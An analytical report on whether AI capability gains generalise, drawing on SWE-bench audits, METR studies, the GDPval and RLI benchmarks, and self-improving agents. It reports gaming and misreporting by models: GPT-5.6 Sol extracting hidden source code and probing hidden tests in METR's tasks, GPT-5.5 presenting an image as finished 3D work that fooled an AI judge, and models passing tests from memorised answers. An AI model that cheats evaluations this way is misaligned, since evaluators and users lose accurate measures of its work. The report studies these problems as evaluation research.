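Both probabilities on the right are the model's before training. Suppose it chooses algebra 30% of the time, symmetry 10% and a search through every case 60%, and maths training favours algebra and symmetry equally. If only algebra solves a new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 30/40, or 75%. If only the search works, the chance of choosing it falls from 60% to zero. The same change can therefore help one task and harm another without adding any new strategy. The mathematics relies on strong assumptions,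 such as that the model's representations of the training problems don't overlap, so real effects should be less extreme.

The model also explains why a trained system can do better on one attempt and worse over many. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's one-attempt score from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. Both scores rose on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded. Higher benchmark scores can therefore come from using existing abilities more reliably, reaching solutions that were once very rare, or both.

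### An undisclosed game and rare programming languages

Leading developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to repeat these experiments on their models. Epoch AI instead uses tests that developers are unlikely to have trained for. One example is a set of chess-like puzzles from its undisclosed game, but practice on similar games could have contributed to models' progress.

MirrorCode tests whether coding skill transfers between programming languages. METR funded the benchmark and helped to develop it (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). A model must rebuild an existing program from scratch, usually once in Go, a popular language, and once in Ada, a much rarer one. If models needed separate practice in every language, their scores should fall sharply in languages with little code to learn from. Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well in the rare languages as in the common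 ones.

Each attempt at these tasks can last seven days and use 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored only about 30%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Models have probably seen the original programs in pre-training, but memory alone does not explain the results, because the models rebuilt some programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation and failed on others for which it did.

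This is strong evidence against the view that developers must train every skill separately, at least for skills this similar. Programming languages share most of their underlying ideas, and a model can plan a program in much the same way for Go and Ada. Like the puzzles, MirrorCode covers only work that a computer can check.

### Sutskever's two students

In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever said he found it confusing that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic effects lagged behind. Web Directions' summary of the interview, published under the same title, lists two explanations he considered. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may unintentionally train for the tests by taking inspiration from evaluations when they design training environments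 (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning).

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other does well after much less practice and has some broader talent that should help more in a later career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, but even more so, according to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*.

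The models tuned for SWE-bench fit this description well. Sutskever helped build some of the leading models at OpenAI, so his account of how developers choose training tasks deserves attention, but he offered it as a possible explanation, not a measured result. Long practice in one field can also transfer to others, as it did in the experiments with maths and coding.

The main reply is that developers no longer train for a single benchmark. If they add enough different training environments, a model may do best by learning methods that work in all of them. Training on varied text gave GPT-3, a 2020 language model, many language skills. Some people expect a similar "GPT-3 moment for RL", in which reinforcement learning (RL) across many environments improves all of a model's abilities at once. Epoch AI considers this entirely possible but unproven, especially for tasks far from the training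 data.

Some of the controlled evidence supports this reply. The benefits of varied pre-training text appeared only after more than five benchmarks, so experiments with one or two training tasks could miss a similar effect in reinforcement learning. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 maths problems, Qwen's planning score rose further, from 66.1% to 72.1%, and even its maths score on AIME 2024 rose, from 33.1% to 46.2%. But the model was worse at following instructions and using tools than when it was trained on maths alone.

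Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, suggested aiming for models that can learn from one environment and improve at something else, instead of continuing to add environments. A system that depends on having varied environments would need people, or another system, to keep supplying them for new kinds of task.

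## Passing software tests and doing software work

Tuning models for SWE-bench did little to improve their scores on other programming tests. Leading models have improved on many such tests at the same time, but a company that uses them wants working software, and passing tests is only an early step towards it. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject code edits that pass the tests. Directing and correcting a model may take a developer longer than writing the code without it. Someone must also review and release even good code before anyone can use it.

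### Faults in the tests

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

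The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution, which affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

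The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

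Overly strict tests can lower a model's score, while remembering the answers can raise it. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the name can pass where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect models' exposure to it during training, but its audit did not measure how many points came from memory.

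OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

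If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% without passing any of them, so a score of 80.3% means passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and this was the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark. Other broken tasks have unstated requirements, which models may have guessed or remembered. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

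### Patches that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test checks only what a program can check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions in full and found none that a maintainer could merge (accept into the project) without changes.

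Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. These were rough estimates by people who had not written the original code, and both projects have very high standards.

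In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

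The faults in the patches varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches worked and failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

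For the review, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the models cannot meet the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths:

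chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete 67% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon depends heavily on how success is scored. METR applied the method to the SWE-bench patches and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length.

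Cheating creates a different problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

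| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. Most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve of its success rate falls to 50% only at lengths beyond the longest tasks, and a few results determine how far beyond. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

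Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have completed the task without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The measure also depends on how messy the tasks are. Real work often has unwritten requirements, and no program can fully check the result. METR's 2025 comparison separates the difficulty of working in a real codebase from that of meeting unwritten standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, succeeded on 38% of real tasks averaging 1.3 hours, close to the rate expected from that horizon. The coding itself was therefore no harder than in METR's own tasks. The success rate fell to zero only when reviewers also considered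 documentation, tests and style.

METR chose tasks with clear descriptions and many tests, so this comparison does not show how models cope when the goal itself is unclear.

### Trials with experienced developers

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of whether AI saves developers time, which neither tests nor maintainers' verdicts measure. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified by then. The slowdown is less surprising if a typical patch needed substantial repair, as in METR's later comparison.

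METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimates that this time AI shortened their tasks by 18% (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer). For the 47 new developers, it estimates that AI shortened tasks by 4% (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include no effect.

METR does not trust these estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many tasks where AI would probably have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several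 agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. The first trial had shown that developers' own reports are not a reliable substitute for measurement. The follow-up gives reason to doubt that the 19% slowdown describes current tools, but it does not establish how much those tools help.

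### Output in organisations

Records of developers' output avoid the problem of withheld tasks, though AI tools are not randomly assigned. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

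Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this increase came from company-wide changes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods put the average increase at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

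A target for the number of pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose even faster than the total. This suggests that developers really did more work, but it doesn't show how valuable that work was.

Reviewing became the difficult part, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

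Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from the first lines to the finished release. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank as the work came closer to users:

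| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level, with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. A single stage with equal weights for code and human review, both starting at 1, would follow this formula:

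output = [½ · code^(−3) + ½ · review^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights on code and review are invented for illustration, and the full model has several such stages.

The same pattern would appear if much of the extra code had little value, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. They also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

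### Explanations of the gap

These results fit three explanations of why high test scores have produced smaller practical gains. Models may have narrow skills that work only on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The scoring rule may be too narrow, rewarding models for passing tests but not for everything else that makes code acceptable. Or models may do their part well while people elsewhere in the process limit the gains.

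Memorised SWE-bench answers support the narrow-skill explanation, and the results from older code may too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit the models better. But an extreme version of the narrow-skill explanation doesn't fit the evidence, because models did useful work in the company's private code and passed tests on real tasks from outside SWE-bench.

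A narrow scoring rule explains METR's reviews better. Many of the faults concerned documentation, style and missing tests, which SWE-bench does not score. A model might avoid them if someone asked it to or let it revise. At He's company, developers could correct the code before submitting it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged there at the same rate as others, after adjusting for size and author, although review had also become more lenient.

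The scoring rule can also create a real gap in skill if developers use the same tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, because the model is then not rewarded for qualities the tests don't measure. METR suggests that language models could judge and reward those qualities, but it is unclear whether this works well for messier tasks.

Bottlenecks can explain why 2.8 times as many commits led to only 1.3 times as many releases, but not why maintainers rejected patches in METR's review, where nothing was waiting in a queue. Projects can relieve a bottleneck by checking less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically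 reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests in the public repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. The median difference was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor.

The explanations also overlap, since code that needs 26 minutes of repair makes the human bottleneck worse. An experiment could separate them by giving agents the maintainers' full standards and letting them revise their patches after comments, as human contributors do. If acceptance rose to the human level of 68%, the main problems would be the scoring rule and the lack of feedback. If it stayed low on unfamiliar projects, the models would probably lack the skill. If maintainers accepted the patches but releases still did not increase, better coding models alone would do little to increase them.

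## Paid work measured two ways: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Programs can check much of the work in software, but most other paid work produces a report, a drawing or a recording that a person has to judge. In 2025 researchers released two benchmarks of such work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI). The best model at GDPval's launch matched or beat professionals in nearly half of all comparisons, while the best agent on RLI completed one project in forty.

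### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within those sectors, these are the occupations that people do mostly on a computer and that account for the most pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work. The published scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks.

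The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built RLI from existing projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The researchers left out projects that involve teamwork or conversations with clients. They also left out the main writing categories, because AI could already do many of those projects.

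| | GDPval (public tasks) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, drawings, audio, web apps |
| Human working time | Median 5 hours, mean 9.5 | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 |
| Value of the work | Median $175, mean $398 | Median $200, mean $633 |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
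| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83.0% (March 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

### A sales quote and an engagement ring

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a GDPval task in which the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces an Excel file.

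A professional in the same occupation then sees the request and two unlabelled quotes, one from the model and one from a person, and chooses the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the launch scores, OpenAI had each model do every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. If the model's quote won three of the nine comparisons and tied one, its score for the task would be 4/9, or 44%.

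In one RLI project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent receives a photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Three evaluators compare the result with the human freelancer's and give it 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it is as good as the freelancer's, and 3 if it is better. The project counts as automated if the majority verdict is a 2 or a 3.

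According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models did. But the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted the work. The project therefore added nothing to the model's score, despite the improvement.

### How the design affects the scores

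Models score lower on RLI than on GDPval, and RLI's longer projects alone explain little of that gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. In the July RLI results, however, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Models finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes, yet could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

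Missing context does not explain it either, because both benchmarks supply nearly everything a worker needs. But missing context does affect how well the scores carry over to ordinary work. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files.

The type of output matters more. Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations from the launch and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Agents often missed mistakes that they could have found only by viewing or operating their work. Leaving out the writing categories lowered RLI scores further, whereas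 over half of GDPval's tasks involve research.

Poor tools held down the first RLI scores. Agents usually had an hour per project, and Brand and Burnham note that the computers came with little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Better tools alone were not enough. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 4% after the team had extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% with the same scaffold. Most of that difference probably comes from the model, because Fable 5's larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, mainly reflects its higher running cost.

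The two benchmarks' thresholds for success are more similar than they sound, because both compare the AI's work with a professional's. GDPval's standard is in one respect stricter than client acceptance, since usable work can still lose to the human version. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged about 29% of its deliverables to be bad or catastrophic and 23% to be better than the human version. Most of the rest were usable but weaker. Counting every usable deliverable as a success would therefore raise GDPval scores and widen the gap between the two benchmarks.

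How the benchmarks handle disagreement between graders may matter more. GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time. If a model's work were always worse than the human professional's, but each grader mistakenly preferred it 20% of the time, the model would score 20% on GDPval and about 10% under RLI's majority vote. When RLI launched, Mazeika and colleagues also checked every apparent success, which would have removed most of the mistaken ones.

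RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, barely more than the roughly 94% expected if two people each rejected 97% of projects at random. The team also rechecked 50 random projects for wrongly rejected work and found none. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best launch score.

### Whether progress has moved together

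Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval. That score combines 60% wins and 14% ties. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March, it reported 83.0% for that model and 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis also ranks models on the GDPval tasks, but it uses an AI judge to compare each model's work with other models' work rather than a person's. In June it ranked Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5, and the two models were in the same order on RLI a month later.

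Experience with RLI suggests that such rankings are more reliable than the size of the differences between scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. It ranked newer models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A judge would see this only by opening the 3D file. If a developer used such a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, training could reward the model for faking finished work.

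For several months, large gains on GDPval came with very small ones on RLI. GPT-5 won 39% of its GDPval comparisons and GPT-5.2 won 50% at its highest reasoning setting, but their RLI scores rose only from 1.7% to 2.5% (four projects to six). The best RLI score then rose from 4.2% to 15.8% (ten projects to about 38) in the first half of 2026. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but by the usual formula for a proportion, the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 11% to 20%. Chance could therefore easily explain the rise from 1.7% to 2.5%, but the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% is too large to be chance.

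### Narrow skill or a harder test

Models could score very differently on two benchmarks even if both measure one common ability. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curves, scores on a hard benchmark barely move until models reach a certain level of ability, then rise quickly. The scores have roughly followed this pattern, and GDPval scores also closely track scores on academic benchmarks in Zhu's factor analysis.

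The failures fit separate skills better than general capability. Success on RLI depends much more on the type of work than on how demanding a project is for a professional, but difficulty should matter more if RLI were simply a harder test. Models also had different strengths on GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and appearance and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The recent gains on RLI could come from a general advance or from extra training in computer use and visual work.

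Progress within text-based work looks broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 tasks. It reports mostly continuous improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. This counts against the idea that developers master one office task at a time. But the study covers only text tasks that language models can attempt, so it does not show whether the gains extend to 3D models or video.

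The evidence best supports the view that models are broadly skilled at text and office documents but much weaker at visual or interactive work. To measure how much skill with office documents carries over to visual work, a developer could train one copy of a model on office documents and another on visual projects, then test both on RLI. Separately, grading writing projects by RLI's rules would show how much of the gap between GDPval and RLI scores comes from the type of work.

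### What a score is worth

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model once, checking the result and redoing the task if it was not good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

In this analysis, a task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The model works 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. A model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. The estimate assumes that the expert redoes every losing task from scratch, which understates the time saved, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that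 nobody catches.

The same reasoning applies to costs on RLI. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, including failed attempts, compared with an average freelance price of $633. Actual spending was lower because many projects finished under budget. A client could also reduce the cost by trying AI only on the kinds of project where it usually succeeds.

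Both benchmarks measure only part of a job. They give the system one complete set of instructions and grade one final result, whereas workers ask questions, revise drafts and find out what a client really wants. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Its public tasks involve 208 (14%) of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted from a US government database. Brand and Burnham compare the two benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers a narrow part of a profession. They expect that as scores rise, AI assistants will become more useful and people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

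### Evidence from companies and the freelance market

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, which cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. This is weak evidence of productivity gains, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count does not show whether the remaining staff and their AI tools produced as much as before.

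The freelance market is closer to what RLI measures. In early 2026 Upwork told investors that AI was reducing business in contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes RLI's median project. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that project postings on Upwork fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation in 2025. The large fall in writing fits the decision to leave that work out of RLI. But AI may not be the only cause, because postings in IT and networking also fell by 27%, and in the first half of 2026 the whole market fell by 19.1% and entry-level projects by 29.3%.

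A longer study found a smaller effect. In a working paper described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors. One would expect this if clients thought AI had narrowed the difference between average and good freelancers.

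AI also creates paid work. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects had larger budgets, took more hours and combined skills in new ways. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is compatible with the decline in small contracts, since a client who uses AI for simple tasks may still hire someone for a larger project that combines them.

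## Agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

An AI agent that writes software can also work on its own code, so an agent that gets better at a coding benchmark might also get better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this idea with an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Jenny Zhang also led the later Hyperagents project, in which an agent can rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements as well. Researchers have tested agents from both systems on tasks not used in the search, which provides evidence of how far the gains transfer.

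### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on a benchmark instead. It also keeps a varied population of agents, as biological evolution does.

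The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model, a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can only show or overwrite a whole file. The DGM then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a request to a software engineer.
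3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and on how many working children it already has:

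weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This stops the search from building only on the highest-scoring agents.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike those of the models that developers tuned for SWE-bench, so every gain comes from the scaffold. An 80-round run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

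### What the agents changed

The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 50.0% of a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, raised the score on the full set from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Many of the changes were practical. One revision let the editing tool show a chosen range of lines, and another let it replace an exact piece of text instead of the whole file. A third made the agent check its finished patch and try again if the patch was empty or changed only test files. Some agents also began making several attempts and using a model to choose the best.

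Human programmers had already built similar features. OpenHands, a human-written scaffold, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). On SWE-bench, the DGM therefore turned a poor scaffold into one about as good as the best open scaffold the benchmark's team had checked. On Polyglot, it did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for more than a year.

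### Whether better coders are better self-improvers

The DGM depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that editing an agent is itself a coding task. They also compared the full system with weaker versions, including one in which the first agent made every edit, so the improver never got better. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller sample that guided the search.

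| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds only on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the search still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require agents to get better at improving agents. The rest fits the assumption, as does the larger share of children that could still edit code in the full system, 51.3% compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its ten-point lead there is probably more than noise.

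But the assumption covers only part of self-improvement. The agent implements changes that o1 has selected, and o1 works from prompts that people wrote and the DGM cannot edit. A coding score is weak evidence of skill at finding the right thing to improve.

The Polyglot run also used two models, o3-mini when the agents attempted the benchmark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they edited themselves. A change that helped only o3-mini would raise an agent's score without making it better at editing itself.

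### Transfer between SWE-bench and Polyglot

The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although the search had never used a Polyglot task. Its gain can be compared with the gain from evolving an agent on Polyglot directly:

transferred share = (28.9 − 14.2) / (30.7 − 14.2) = 14.7 / 16.5 = 89%

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%, and direct evolution had raised it to 50.0%:

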